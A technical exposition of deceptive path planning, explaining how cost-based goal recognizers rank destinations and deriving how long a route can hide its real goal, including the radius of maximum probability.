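# Deceptive path planning against approximate goal recognizers

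## Hiding a destination from an observer: the problem and its terms

Deceptive path planning is the problem of finding a route to a destination that keeps an observer from working out, for as long as possible, where the traveller is going. It combines two older problems in artificial intelligence: path planning, which finds a way from one place to another, and goal recognition, which infers an agent's goal from its movements. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) traces the subject to early work on robots that move deceptively around people and on reconnaissance by teams of vehicles. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina stated the problem formally in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), using a convoy as their introductory example.

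A convoy is escorting a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An observer is tracking the convoy and will send an assassin as soon as she knows where it is going. The problem is to find the route that gives her the least chance of identifying the destination in time.

The convoy cannot avoid being seen, and it must eventually arrive. It can choose only its route, so any deception ends somewhere before the destination. Masters and Sardina call the final step at which the observer is still deceived the last deceptive point. How far along the route a deception can last depends on how the observer infers the destination, and in most of this research the observer is a program that uses approximations.

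### Routes, candidate goals and probabilities

A map for path planning is a graph made up of locations, links between them, and a cost for travelling each link. Here, the cost is distance. A path is a sequence of linked locations, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its links. The optimal cost between two locations is the cost of the lowest-cost path between them. Programs usually find this path with some version of A*, a search method from 1968 that extends the most promising partial paths first.

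Goal recognition runs the other way. The observer starts with the map, the agent's starting point, a finite list of candidate goals and a sequence of places where she has seen the agent, possibly with gaps. She also has a prior for each goal, which is the probability she gave it before seeing anything. What she wants is the posterior, the probability of each goal given what she has seen. Bayes' rule connects the two:

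P(g | O) = α · P(O | g) · P(g)

Here g is a goal, O is the observations, and α is the constant that makes the posteriors sum to 1. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability of observing those movements if the agent is heading for g.

Suppose the convoy's observer gives each of the five destinations a prior of one fifth. The convoy turns north, and she estimates that a convoy bound for the airport is twice as likely to make that turn as one bound for any of the other four. The airport's posterior rises to one third, and each of the others falls to one sixth. Because the priors were equal, the posteriors depend only on the likelihoods.

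Masters and Sardina define a deceptive path-planning problem as a map, a start, a real goal, a list of candidate goals and a model of the observer, which is a rule that gives her posterior over the candidate goals at every step. Whether a route is deceptive depends on how the observer infers goals from movement, so a route that fools one recognizer can reveal the real goal to another.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

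Masters and Sardina took their account of deception from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley's book *Cheating* (1982). Bell and Whaley divide all deception into "hiding the real" and "showing the false", each with three varieties. One can hide something by blending it into its background, disguising it, or "dazzling", which means confusing a pursuer who already knows it is there. One can show the false by imitating something, inventing something, or decoying, as a bird does when it flutters away from its nest as if injured.

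Their example of dazzling comes from 1944, when General Patton's Third Army had to move north to relieve Bastogne. His planners knew that radio traffic would reveal the move, so they sent movement orders to five different "Third Armies", only one of which was real. The convoy is in a similar position. Its observer knows that it exists and is going somewhere, so the convoy can use dazzling or decoying but not camouflage.

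The technical literature calls hiding the real *dissimulation* and showing the false *simulation*. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) describes simulation as telling a lie and dissimulation as a lie of omission. For path planning, Masters and Sardina define both as conditions on the observer's posterior. Simulation occurs at a step when some other candidate goal, a decoy, is strictly more probable than the real goal. Dissimulation occurs when some other candidate is at least as probable as the real goal. Every case of simulation is therefore also dissimulation, which agrees with Bell and Whaley's rule that all showing involves hiding. A step is truthful if the real goal is strictly the most probable, and deceptive otherwise. When the priors are equal, even the first step is deceptive, because all the goals then tie.

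Masters and Sardina measure simulation by the gap between the probability of the leading decoy and that of the real goal. They measure the ambiguity created by dissimulation with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For five destinations, entropy ranges from 0 bits when the observer is certain to about 2.3 bits when she finds them all equally likely. Successful simulation leads the controller to send the assassin to the wrong place. After successful dissimulation, she has no idea where to send him but can still guess, and with five equally likely destinations she will be right one time in five.

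### What is hard for the observer

Finding a shortest path takes little computation, and an observer who knows the terrain can do much of it in advance. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), give the example of an airport, where the entrances and boarding gates are fixed, so the security system can store the optimal cost from every entrance to every gate and look it up when a passenger appears.

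The likelihood in Bayes' rule is another matter. Strictly, it is a sum:

P(O | g) = Σ P(π | g), taken over every route π that leads to g and passes through the observed places in order

Even a small map has many routes. On an 11 by 11 grid, an agent that moves only north, south, east or west has 3,003 shortest routes to a goal ten steps north and five steps east of its start. Routes with detours add to that total, which is infinite if the agent can revisit cells.

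In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a goal recognition method that relies on a value for every action in every situation under every goal. This is manageable for a small map. But goal recognition also covers tasks such as stacking, delivering or breaking into a computer network, where a "location" is a complete state of the world. If fifty yes-or-no facts describe that state, there are more than a quadrillion possible states, which is too many to store in a table.

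Finding an optimal plan for tasks like these can take a long time. In one test in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010), the observer watches an agent stack six lettered blocks and has to identify which of 20 words it is spelling. The method solves two planning problems for each candidate word, or 40 in total. When every action was visible, a planner that guarantees optimal plans took about 2,100 seconds on average per recognition problem. A greedy planner that stops at the first plan it finds took about 53 seconds, but it put the right word among the top-ranked candidates only 73% of the time, compared with 100% for the optimal planner. When the observer saw only a tenth of the actions, the greedy planner never ranked the right word at the top, while the optimal planner always did, usually in a tie with several others. The absolute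 times depend on 2010 hardware, so the ratio of roughly forty to one is more informative. An observer who wants a running estimate has to repeat the computation at each new observation.

An observer who suspects deception has an even harder task. She has to work out which route a deceiver bound for each goal would choose, not just which routes are efficient for that goal. His choice depends on what he expects her to conclude, which depends on what she expects of him. Cutting this regress off early helps, but the search remains large. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* describes a 2019 planner by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati that searches over pairs of a world state and an adversary belief state. Even if a belief were only a list of the destinations still possible, the convoy's five destinations would allow 31 such lists for every place on the map.

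### The assumptions that make recognition affordable

To avoid summing over all plans, Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent prefers low-cost plans, with a plan's probability falling exponentially as its cost rises, and that the lowest-cost plan is so much likelier than the rest that the others can be ignored. Ignoring them loses little accuracy if each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability by a large number. The recognizer then needs only the cost difference for each goal, which is roughly how much the cost of the best route rises when it must include what the observer saw.

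The approximation loses accuracy even when nobody is trying to deceive. Masters and Sardina's paper on recognition describes a grid with an obstacle that leaves two shortest routes to a goal on the left and 3,003 to a goal on the right. The observer sees the agent at a point on shortest routes to both. The cost comparison ranks the two goals as equal, but counting routes would lead her to strongly favour the left-hand goal, because an agent going there has only two shortest routes and one of them passes through that point.

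An earlier version, Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), kept only the goals for which some optimal plan matched the observations. A single wasted step could therefore eliminate every candidate, including the true goal. The 2010 version was developed largely to tolerate slightly inefficient agents. This tolerance helps a deceiver because a deliberate detour looks like ordinary inefficiency.

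Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?* (2021), surveyed this family of recognizers and found 20 assumptions in common use, many of them unstated. The ones that matter most for deception are these:

- The agent does not know that anyone is watching, or does not let it affect its behaviour. The traditional name is keyhole recognition, and an observer who always believes herself to be doing it is called naive.
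- The agent has one goal, does not change its mind, and is heading for a place on the observer's list.
- All candidate goals are equally likely at the outset. (Papers often leave it unclear whether the priors then stay fixed or change with each observation, which can alter the result.)
- The agent cares about cost and measures it as the observer does.
- The observer makes no mistakes in handling what she has seen.

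The first assumption probably helps the deceiver most. A person who watched the convoy double back for no visible reason might wonder whether it was trying to shake someone off, but a naive recognizer cannot represent that possibility. Suspicion alone would not show that the convoy was being deceptive, though. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) points out that an agent can look irrational because it is deceptive, because it really is irrational (mad or drunk, for example), or because it counts costs differently. A convoy that avoids narrow streets for safety would also take odd turnings.

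Masters and Sardina thought it reasonable to assume a naive observer for a first or only encounter, but expected an observer who met the same deceiver repeatedly to adapt. In 2021, every deceptive planner based on goal recognition that Masters and Vered knew of still assumed a naive observer. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, still described existing methods as hiding a goal from a passive observer, who watches but does not interfere.

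### A map for the calculations

A small map is enough to show how most of these recognizers behave. The map is open ground, so the optimal cost between two points is the straight-line distance. The agent starts at (0, 0), its real goal is at (−6, 8), and the only decoy is at (6, 8). Both goals are 10 units from the start and 12 units from each other.

An agent dissimulates by walking straight up the middle, where it is equally far from both goals and its position favours neither. At (0, 5), for instance, it is about 6.7 from each. An agent simulates by heading towards the decoy. Halfway there, at (3, 4), it is 5 from the decoy and about 9.8 from the real goal. If it goes all the way to the decoy and then crosses to the real goal, it travels 22 instead of 10. The cost of deception is the extra distance as a share of the shortest route, here 120%.

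A proof about routes like these covers every map and path that meets its premises, but one premise is that the observer follows a stated formula. Computer trials measure what the proofs don't establish, such as how much longer deceptive routes tend to be on maps with walls and corridors. Masters and Sardina ran theirs on 50 problems drawn from two game maps, and the observer was again a program whose formula the planner knew. Only experiments with people can show whether a route fools a person, and Masters and Sardina expected people to differ from the program. Someone who sees the agent reach the decoy and keep walking knows at once that the decoy was not the destination, whereas the cost-based recognizer still fails to identify the real destination for part of the way back. In *Extended Goal Recognition* (2021), Masters, Kirley and Smith separate the question of where an agent is going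 from the question of where an observer believes it is going, and note that models tend to treat the observer as infallible. Human experiments also have limits, since what volunteers conclude from a path on a screen may not apply to a professional controller tracking convoys.

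## Proofs about the observer: why past steps drop out

Working out how long a deception can last requires knowing exactly what the observer computes. Masters and Sardina assumed that she runs a version of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recognizer, simplified for maps. It compares the costs of routes, and with one exception, its ranking of the candidate goals depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. The original recognizer also ignores the steps in between, so the simplification isn't the cause.

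### From plan costs to probabilities

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 recognizer keeps a goal if the optimal cost of reaching it equals the optimal cost of reaching it by a plan that contains the observed actions in order. In their example, an agent starts in room A and may be going to room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. The recognizer keeps rooms I and K because each has a shortest route containing both moves, and drops room C because it has no such route.

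The 2010 recognizer grades the goals instead of filtering them. It needs two costs for each goal:

- the cost of the cheapest plan that contains all the observed actions in order
- the cost of the cheapest plan that does not, because it leaves out at least one of them or puts them in a different order

Ordinary planners have no direct way to avoid a sequence of actions, so Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the planning problem for each observed action. The fact becomes true only when the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner finds the first cost by reaching the goal with the last of these facts true, and the second by reaching it with that fact false. With five destinations, the convoy example requires ten planning problems at every new observation.

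Subtracting the second cost from the first gives the cost difference, Δ. To turn it into a probability, Ramírez and Geffner assume that the likelihood of the observations falls exponentially with the cost of the cheapest plan that contains them, and that the likelihood of not making those observations falls in the same way with the cost of the cheapest plan that avoids them. The agent must do one or the other, so the two likelihoods add up to 1. Dividing the first by their sum gives the score for each goal:

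P(O | g) = e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

This is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve. The score is one half when Δ is zero, approaches 1 as Δ becomes very negative, and approaches 0 as Δ becomes large and positive. Bayes' rule then turns the scores and the priors into probabilities that sum to 1.

The rate parameter β sets how strongly the observer expects efficient behaviour. When β is near zero, the curve is nearly flat and she learns almost nothing from a detour. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, found the results very sensitive to β, which they set to 0.1. On maps where routes typically cost a few hundred units, a rate of 1 tended to give probabilities of 0 or 1, while a rate of 0.01 spread them almost evenly across the goals.

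Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with "Noisy Walk", in which an agent starts at the bottom of an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals, A to F, and takes an inefficient route to E. The 2010 recognizer favours A, B and C for the first three steps, C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11. After step 6, the cost difference is about 3.2 for A and 0.8 for C. At a rate of 1, the scores are about 0.04 and 0.30, so C is more than seven times as likely as A.

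The score also loses information by using the best plan in place of all the others. Suppose a goal has four optimal plans, only one of which contains what the observer saw. An agent choosing among them at random would produce those observations one time in four. The recognizer compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best that does not, and because their costs are equal, it gives a likelihood of one half. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this, and defend the approximation only for cases where the best plan on each side is unique or the two best plans differ in cost. They also assume that actions have predictable effects and that both agent and observer know the starting situation.

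### Subtracting the plain optimal cost

The hard part of this calculation on a map is finding the optimal route that avoids the observations, meaning a route that may pass through any of the observed places but not through all of them in order. A path planner can easily pass through a list of places in order or avoid places marked as obstacles, but it has no standard way to search for a route that meets this condition.

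Masters and Sardina therefore subtract the ordinary optimal cost from the start to the goal:

plain-cost formula: optc(s, O, g) − optc(s, g)

Here optc(s, O, g) is the optimal cost from the start s to the goal g through the observed places O, and optc(s, g) is the optimal cost without having to pass through O. The second term does not depend on O, so the observer needs to calculate it only once for each goal.

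Ramírez and Geffner had considered this subtraction and rejected it. Masters and Sardina proved that it gives the same number as the original formula in almost every case. If the observed route is wasteful for a goal, no optimal route to that goal passes through all the observed places. The lowest-cost route that misses at least one of them is therefore an optimal route, so both formulas subtract the same cost. The same is true if one optimal route passes through all the observed places but another does not.

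The formulas differ only when every optimal route to the goal passes through all the observed places in order. Masters and Sardina call such observations "exclusively optimal". *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain* (2018), an abridgement of their 2017 paper on recognition, gives the example of an agent at the front gate of a house with front and back doors. The only optimal route goes through the gate, and avoiding it means going round to the back. The plain-cost formula gives a cost difference of zero, while the original formula gives a negative number because the route round the back is longer.

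Even then, the two formulas usually rank the goals in the same order. If the observed route is suboptimal for every goal except the house, those other goals all have positive cost differences, so the house ranks first whether its own difference is zero or negative. The rankings can differ only when the observed route is optimal for two or more goals and is the only optimal route for at least one of them.

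Ramírez and Geffner rejected the plain-cost formula because of a case of this kind. An agent that can't move diagonally sets off north. Goal M is straight ahead, and goals L and R are also to the north but off to either side. In Masters and Sardina's version of the example, M is 10 steps away and the shortest route that avoids the observed places takes 12, so its cost difference is −2. L and R have many shortest routes and a cost difference of zero. The original formula ranks M first because someone going to M was more likely to walk straight north. The plain-cost formula ranks all three equally.

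When Masters and Sardina recreated this layout, the two formulas gave similar results. The original formula gave M a probability of 0.342 and the other two goals 0.329 each, while the plain-cost formula gave all three 0.333. Masters and Sardina also pointed out that the original formula applies its reasoning inconsistently. A goal with a single shortest route gets extra credit, but loses it if a second, equally short route misses the observations. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the goals should tie.

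The exception never came up in Masters and Sardina's randomly generated grid problems, where shortest routes are plentiful, but they acknowledge that it is routine on railways and roads. In their example from London's Circle Line, a passenger boards at Edgware Road and the observer next sees her at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street all lie further along the line in that direction. The plain-cost formula ranks the three stations equally, whereas the original formula ranks King's Cross first, Moorgate second and Liverpool Street third, because going the other way round would add more to the journey for a nearer station.

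This disagreement doesn't help an observer much against a deceiver. If the passenger is going to Liverpool Street, one formula leaves her destination in a three-way tie and the other ranks two wrong stations above it. By Masters and Sardina's definition, she is deceptive at Great Portland Street under both formulas, even though she has taken no detour.

### Dropping the route

The plain-cost formula still uses the list of places where the observer has seen the agent. Masters and Sardina's next step removes all of them except the latest, n:

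single-observation formula: optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

This is the remaining distance to the goal minus the distance there was at the start. The proof takes two lines. Let w be the cost of the cheapest route from s to n through the observed places. For any two goals g₁ and g₂,

optc(s, O, g₁) = w + optc(n, g₁) and optc(s, O, g₂) = w + optc(n, g₂)

[w + optc(n, g₁) − optc(s, g₁)] − [w + optc(n, g₂) − optc(s, g₂)] = [optc(n, g₁) − optc(s, g₁)] − [optc(n, g₂) − optc(s, g₂)]

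The distance already travelled is the same whichever goal the agent is heading for, so it cancels when two goals are compared. Both formulas therefore give the same gap between any two goals, and the same ranking, whatever the value of w.

Masters and Sardina first called this "observation-free" recognition. The 2018 abridgement renamed it "single-observation" because the observer still needs to see the agent once. They described the result as counter-intuitive because an observer can rank destinations without watching how the agent behaves over time. They explained in their 2019 paper that it works on a map because the agent's location captures everything relevant about its condition, the observer knows where the agent started, and the agent must have passed through the observed places in the order the observer saw them. The cancellation also works in continuous space, where the agent isn't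 confined to grid cells.

Both formulas are much faster than the original. Masters and Sardina tested them on the Moving-AI benchmarks, a public collection of maps for testing path planners, using landscapes from the game *StarCraft* and layouts of connected rooms. They added extra goals at random, generated routes of varying efficiency, and gave the recognizers between 20% and 80% of the places on each route. According to the abstract of their 2017 paper, the plain-cost formula takes less than half the time of the original. This is roughly what one would expect from removing the harder half of the planning problems.

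The measured savings were larger. In the 2019 tests, which covered 774 problems, the original formula averaged about 17 to 56 seconds per problem on the landscapes, depending on the type of route and observations. The plain-cost formula averaged 1.5 to 3.4 seconds and the single-observation formula 1.3 to 1.7. In the room layouts, averages for the original formula ranged from 58 seconds to more than the three-minute limit, while the plain-cost formula took 3.1 to 7.2 seconds and the single-observation formula 2.6 to 3.5. Some of this gap probably arose because the search used for avoiding observations kept returning to the last observed place by different routes, so a better search might narrow it.

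The original formula failed in mazes with only one route to the goal. No route there avoids the observations, so the cost difference is minus infinity, and the program couldn't produce a set of probabilities. The two simpler formulas identified the right goal in 0.005 and 0.002 seconds.

In every test, the single-observation formula and the other formulas gave the highest or joint-highest probability to the same goal. Their probabilities usually differed because the sigmoid flattens the single-observation formula's values when the cost differences are negative. Adding a large constant greatly reduces this flattening.

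### An agent that has turned back

The single-observation formula ranks goals in the same order as the plain-cost formula, which almost always agrees with Ramírez and Geffner's original formula. So even if an observer records the whole route and runs the original formula after every step, past detours will almost never change how she ranks the goals.

Suppose the agent on the example map walks to the decoy at (6, 8), then heads for the real goal at (−6, 8). When it reaches (3, 8), it is 3 units from the decoy and 9 from the real goal. Both goals are 10 units from the start, so the single-observation formula gives 3 − 10 = −7 for the decoy and 9 − 10 = −1 for the real goal, a gap of 6 in the decoy's favour.

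With exponential scores, in which each goal's score is simply e^(−β × cost difference), and a rate of 1, the decoy's probability is

e⁷ / (e⁷ + e¹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.9975

The agent has already visited the decoy and left, yet the recognizer still gives the decoy a probability close to 1 of being the agent's destination. Including the whole route does not change the gap. The table gives the cost differences, including the distance walked, for three agents that reach the same point by different routes.

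| Route to (3, 8) | Distance walked | Cost difference for the decoy | Cost difference for the real goal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from the start | 8.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| By way of the decoy | 13 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| By way of the real goal | 19 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

With exponential scores, all three agents produce exactly the same probability, because the distance walked multiplies both goals' scores by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. With Ramírez and Geffner's sigmoid and the full cost differences, the ranking stays the same and the probability changes by less than 0.001.

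The recognizer goes wrong because its formula has no term for a destination that the agent reached and then abandoned. After the agent leaves the decoy, the recognizer still allows that it might be making a very inefficient trip there, going out, back a little way and out again, which would take 16 units instead of 10. A trip to the real goal by way of the decoy takes 22 units instead of 10. Both trips are inefficient, but the first wastes less, so the recognizer favors the decoy.

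The decoy's probability then falls as the agent crosses towards the real goal. It is still about 0.88 at (1, 8), and the two goals become equally likely at (0, 8), halfway between them. The agent therefore remains deceptive for the first 6 of the 12 units between the goals, even though it is walking straight towards the real one.

Masters and Sardina noted that an airport gate should arguably get a higher probability if the agent has walked directly towards it than if the agent has zigzagged between many others on the way. Neither their formula nor the original can make this distinction, and they attribute this limitation to the assumption that the agent is rational.

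The exact cancellation depends on subtracting costs. Masters and Sardina contrast their method with Vered and Kaminka's, which uses the ratio of the two costs instead of the difference. If we divide the optimal cost by the cost of the route through the observations and scale the results to sum to 1, the decoy's probability at (3, 8) is about 0.60 for an agent that came straight from the start and 0.58 for one that has already visited the decoy. The detour now lowers the decoy's probability slightly, but the decoy is still the most probable goal.

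The observer could also account for past steps by using each new probability as the prior for the next calculation. But each calculation already includes all the earlier observations, so she would count the agent's early movements again at every step. If the agent had spent a long time near the decoy, this could make her even more confident in the wrong goal.

### One map for both sides

Because the ranking at a location doesn't depend on how the agent got there, an observer can calculate it before the agent arrives. Masters and Sardina call the result a heatmap, which gives the probability of each goal at every location for a known starting point. Making a heatmap takes a path-planning call for each goal at each location, although one search outwards from each goal can find the same distances with much less computation. The observer then only has to look up the agent's position.

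At an airport, this would let a guard check someone acting suspiciously without having followed them through the terminal. If security staff care about one gate, they can watch only the areas where that gate ranks first and start tracking people who enter them. A building with several entrances needs a separate heatmap for each.

A deceiver can make the same heatmap. Masters and Sardina planned deceptive routes using the fact that the observer's probabilities at any location stay the same however the agent reaches it and however often it returns. The deceiver therefore doesn't have to work out what the observer would believe after every possible sequence of steps. It can label each location as truthful or deceptive before setting out, then use an ordinary path planner to find a route that stays in deceptive areas for as long as possible.

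If all the goals have equal priors, he can reproduce her ranking from the map, the starting point and her list of candidate goals, without knowing every detail of her recognizer. The rate parameter changes how confident she is but not which goal comes first. The same is true of the scoring curve, as long as a lower cost difference always gives a higher probability.

In the example map, both goals are equally far from the start, so the goal nearer to the agent ranks first. The real goal is on the left, so the heatmap marks every location left of the centre line as truthful and every location to the right as deceptive. Locations on the line are also deceptive because the goals tie there. Every route to the real goal must eventually cross into truthful territory, and how close the agent can be to the goal when it crosses depends on the radius of maximum probability.

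The labels depend on the starting point. If the agent starts at (−6, 0), directly below the real goal, it is 8 units from the real goal and about 14.4 from the decoy. Suppose it later appears at (−2, 8), 4 units from the real goal and 8 from the decoy. It is now 4 units closer to the real goal than when it started, but 6.4 units closer to the decoy, so the recognizer favours the decoy even though the real goal is half as far away. A deceiver who can choose the starting point may therefore gain from starting close to the real goal.

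### Where the cancellation fails

Many recognition problems involve more than location. In the original framework, an observer watches actions such as picking up a key or stacking a block, and the agent's situation includes everything those actions have changed.

The plain-cost formula still works for these tasks because it only compares the costs of complete plans. Masters and Sardina suggest that the exception may be even rarer here, since people can often do the steps in a different order at no extra cost. For example, someone cooking pasta can open the packet before or after filling the pan. If the observer sees one order, the other order gives a plan of equal cost that doesn't match her observations, so the two formulas agree.

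The single-observation formula also requires the latest observation to reveal the agent's complete situation, or at least every fact that affects the cost of reaching each goal. Otherwise, the cheapest way to have reached the current point may depend on the goal, in which case the cost of past steps no longer cancels.

Masters and Sardina illustrate this with a car that sets off with 10 litres of petrol. It needs 8 litres to reach one goal and 12 to reach the other. An observer sees it at several points along the road. If the car is heading for the nearer goal, the lowest-cost route through those points is direct, but if it is heading for the other, it must have stopped for petrol. The distance travelled before the latest sighting therefore depends on the goal, so w is no longer the same for both. A fuel reading at that sighting would solve the problem, because the observer could then work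 out the cost of reaching the car's actual situation.

In another of their examples, an agent may be planning to shoot an ambassador or go on holiday. The observer sees him load a gun and later arrive at an airport. If she uses only the last observation, she can't tell whether he is carrying a gun or a suitcase. The plain-cost formula also counts loading the gun, which is wasted effort for someone going on holiday, so it favours the assassination. Past actions do help her here, and a deceiver who wanted to use a precomputed map would need the map to include what he is carrying as well as where he is.

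Finding out which facts matter can be difficult. In a kitchen with only one glass, an agent may want a glass of milk or a cup of tea. It takes the glass, drops and breaks it, and then gets milk from the fridge. An observer who uses only the last action thinks that both drinks are still possible, while one who saw the glass break knows that the drink must be tea.

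## Proofs about the path: how close to the goal deception can last

The cost-based recognizer ranks the goals at each place the same way regardless of how the agent got there, so a planner can compare routes by the places they pass through. Masters and Sardina use three measures. Magnitude is how strongly a single step misleads the observer, and density depends on how many steps give the real goal away. Extent, the only measure for which they proved a limit, is how close the agent gets to the real goal before the deception ends.

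### Magnitude

The magnitude of a step is the gap between the leading decoy and the real goal for simulation, and entropy for dissimulation. On the example map, with exponential scores and a rate of 1, the gap is about 0.995 at (3, 8), close to the decoy, and zero on the centre line. The formula for entropy is:

dissimulation = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g), summed over all candidate goals

The 2017 paper omits the minus sign, apparently by mistake. Without the sign, the value is highest when the observer is certain, so a planner that maximised this value would head for the places it should avoid.

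Masters and Sardina left magnitude for later work, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues took it up in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* (2020). Their planner looks for the route with the highest total magnitude, weighted by distance, within a distance budget. They repeat the entropy formula without its minus sign, but their program probably included it, because the dissimulating agent in one of their tests begins by walking in a loop. With equal priors, all the goals tie at the start, so entropy is highest there. Maximising entropy therefore favours lingering near the start, while a planner that followed the printed formula would leave at once.

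Even with the right sign, entropy doesn't measure whether the observer is correct. If there are two goals and she is 90% sure of one, the entropy is about 0.47 bits whether that goal is the real one or the decoy.

Xu and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the two magnitudes. The simulation gap cannot exceed 1, but the maximum entropy grows with the number of goals, from 1 bit for two goals to 2.3 bits for five. Equal weights therefore give entropy more influence as goals are added. This may explain why their combined routes performed like simulation with up to three candidate goals and like dissimulation with more.

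### Density and the last deceptive point

Density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps on the route, so a route with ten truthful steps has a density of 0.1. Densities can only be compared between routes on the same map, because halving the size of the grid cells roughly doubles the number of truthful steps.

There is always at least one truthful step, because the agent eventually reaches the real goal and stays there. Masters and Sardina assume in a footnote that the observer watches for one more moment and sees that the agent has stopped. They need this assumption when the real goal lies on the way to a decoy, because the recognizer still ranks the two goals equally as the agent arrives.

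Masters and Sardina also define the first truthful point as the first truthful step on a route. A route is strongly deceptive if this point comes immediately after the last deceptive point, and weakly deceptive if there are truthful steps before the last deceptive point.

A planner can't judge whether a route is safe from its extent alone. On the example map, an agent that walks up the centre line to (0, 8) and then turns left to the real goal follows a strongly deceptive route. Suppose another agent goes first to (−2, 4), then to (2, 8), and then left to the real goal. Its last deceptive point is also (0, 8), but it spends about 7.3 units left of the centre line before crossing to the right. An observer who sent the assassin during that time would send him to the real goal.

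Under these definitions, a step can be deceptive whether or not it is part of a detour. A shortest route to the real goal is deceptive if it is also a shortest route to a decoy, while a longer route can be truthful throughout if its detours stay on the real goal's side of the map.

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) defines deception by efficiency instead. It counts an action as truthful if an optimal plan from the agent's current situation to the real goal could start with it, and as deceptive otherwise. Its counterpart to density is the share of a plan's actions that are deceptive. These definitions don't depend on a particular recognizer, and they also work for tasks other than navigation.

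The two definitions give different results for the agent that walks to the decoy and then crosses to the real goal, a journey of 22 units. Masters and Sardina would count the first 16 units, up to the midpoint between the goals, as deceptive. Price and colleagues would count only the 10 units to the decoy, since every step after that is on the shortest route to the real goal.

Oddly, under their definition, whether the route up the centre line is deceptive depends on which moves are allowed. On open ground, each step up the line is deceptive because a slanting route to the real goal would be shorter. On a grid that allows only north, south, east and west moves, the same steps are truthful because a shortest route can go north before it goes west. In both cases, the cost-based recognizer ranks the two goals equally all the way up the line. So the definition tracks wasted movement more closely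 than it tracks what an observer would believe.

### Deceiving longer and deceiving further

Masters and Sardina use two routes to the same goal to explain why counting the steps before the last deceptive point fails as a measure of extent. On one route, that point comes at step 312, with 200 steps still to go, and on the other it comes at step 203, with 10 to go. The first deception lasts longer, but the agent on the second route is much closer to its goal when the deception ends. An agent could also increase the count indefinitely by circling the decoy.

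They therefore measure progress by path completion:

path completion = optimal cost from start to goal − optimal cost from the current place to the goal

The paper compares path completion to tracking a project by how much work remains, regardless of how much effort people have wasted. The measure separates what the paper calls "deceiving longer" from "deceiving further". On the example map, an agent that has walked 10 units to the decoy has a path completion of 10 − 12 = −2, because it is now further from the real goal than when it started.

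An older measure, "worst-case distinctiveness", is the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced it in 2014 to help people design buildings and other environments where goals are easy to recognize. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes Keren and colleagues' first example, in which an agent can walk four steps straight ahead before it has to turn left or right towards its goal. Blocking a single move reduces the measure from four to zero.

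This works well if agents always take optimal routes. If they can take detours of any length, there is no maximum, so Keren and colleagues later gave the agent a limited budget for detours. Path completion needs no budget because it can never exceed the optimal cost from the start to the goal. Masters and Sardina add that redesigning a building in this way can help a deceiver who uses simulation, because a layout that makes goals clear early also lets the deceiver signal a false goal early.

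### The radius of maximum probability

The maximum path completion at the last deceptive point depends on three optimal costs: a from the start to the real goal, b from the start to the decoy, and c between the two goals.

Consider a place on a shortest route between the goals, at distance r from the real goal and so c − r from the decoy. Under the single-observation formula, the goals are equally likely when their cost differences are the same:

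r − a = (c − r) − b

r = (c + a − b) / 2

Masters and Sardina call this distance the radius of maximum probability. At every point closer to the real goal than this radius, the recognizer ranks the real goal first.

Their derivation puts the tipping point on the route between the goals without showing that no deceptive place elsewhere is closer to the real goal. The missing step is short. Take any place at distance x from the real goal. It must be at least c − x from the decoy, because otherwise one could travel between the goals through that place for less than c, the optimal cost. If the place is deceptive, the cost difference for the real goal is at least as high as the decoy's, so

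x − a ≥ (c − x) − b

Rearranging this gives x ≥ (c + a − b) / 2, so no deceptive place can be closer than r.

The radius is half the difference between the length of a trip from the start to the decoy through the real goal, a + c, and the length of a direct trip, b. On the example map, the indirect trip is 22 units and the direct one is 10, so the radius is 6. The tipping point is (0, 8), halfway between the goals.

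With several decoys, the planner calculates a distance for each and takes the smallest. The 2017 formula takes the minimum over every candidate goal, including the real one, for which the expression is always zero, so read literally it gives every goal a radius of zero. Masters and Sardina corrected this in 2019 by leaving the real goal out of the minimum. The calculation doesn't need any probabilities. For the convoy's five destinations, it needs nine optimal costs, five from the start and four between the real goal and the others.

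The theorem is that the last deceptive point on any route is at least as far from the real goal as the radius, because every place inside the radius is truthful. The highest possible path completion at that point is therefore *a* minus the radius, which is 4 out of 10 on the example map. On open ground, an agent can reach this limit by going to the tipping point and then straight to the real goal.

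Reaching the limit may not be worth the extra distance. If the agent leaves the centre line at (0, 8) instead of (0, 5), the distance it walks with its goal revealed falls from about 6.7 units to 6, but its whole journey grows from about 11.7 units to 14. It walks about 2.3 units farther to shorten the revealed part by about 0.7.

Outside the radius, the recognizer may or may not rank the goal first. In a grid example from the 2019 paper, one goal has a radius of about 3.5. The recognizer ranks a different goal first at a place only 4 units away, but ranks this goal first at another place about 10 units away. The radius measures travel cost, so a place just across a wall from the goal may be well outside it.

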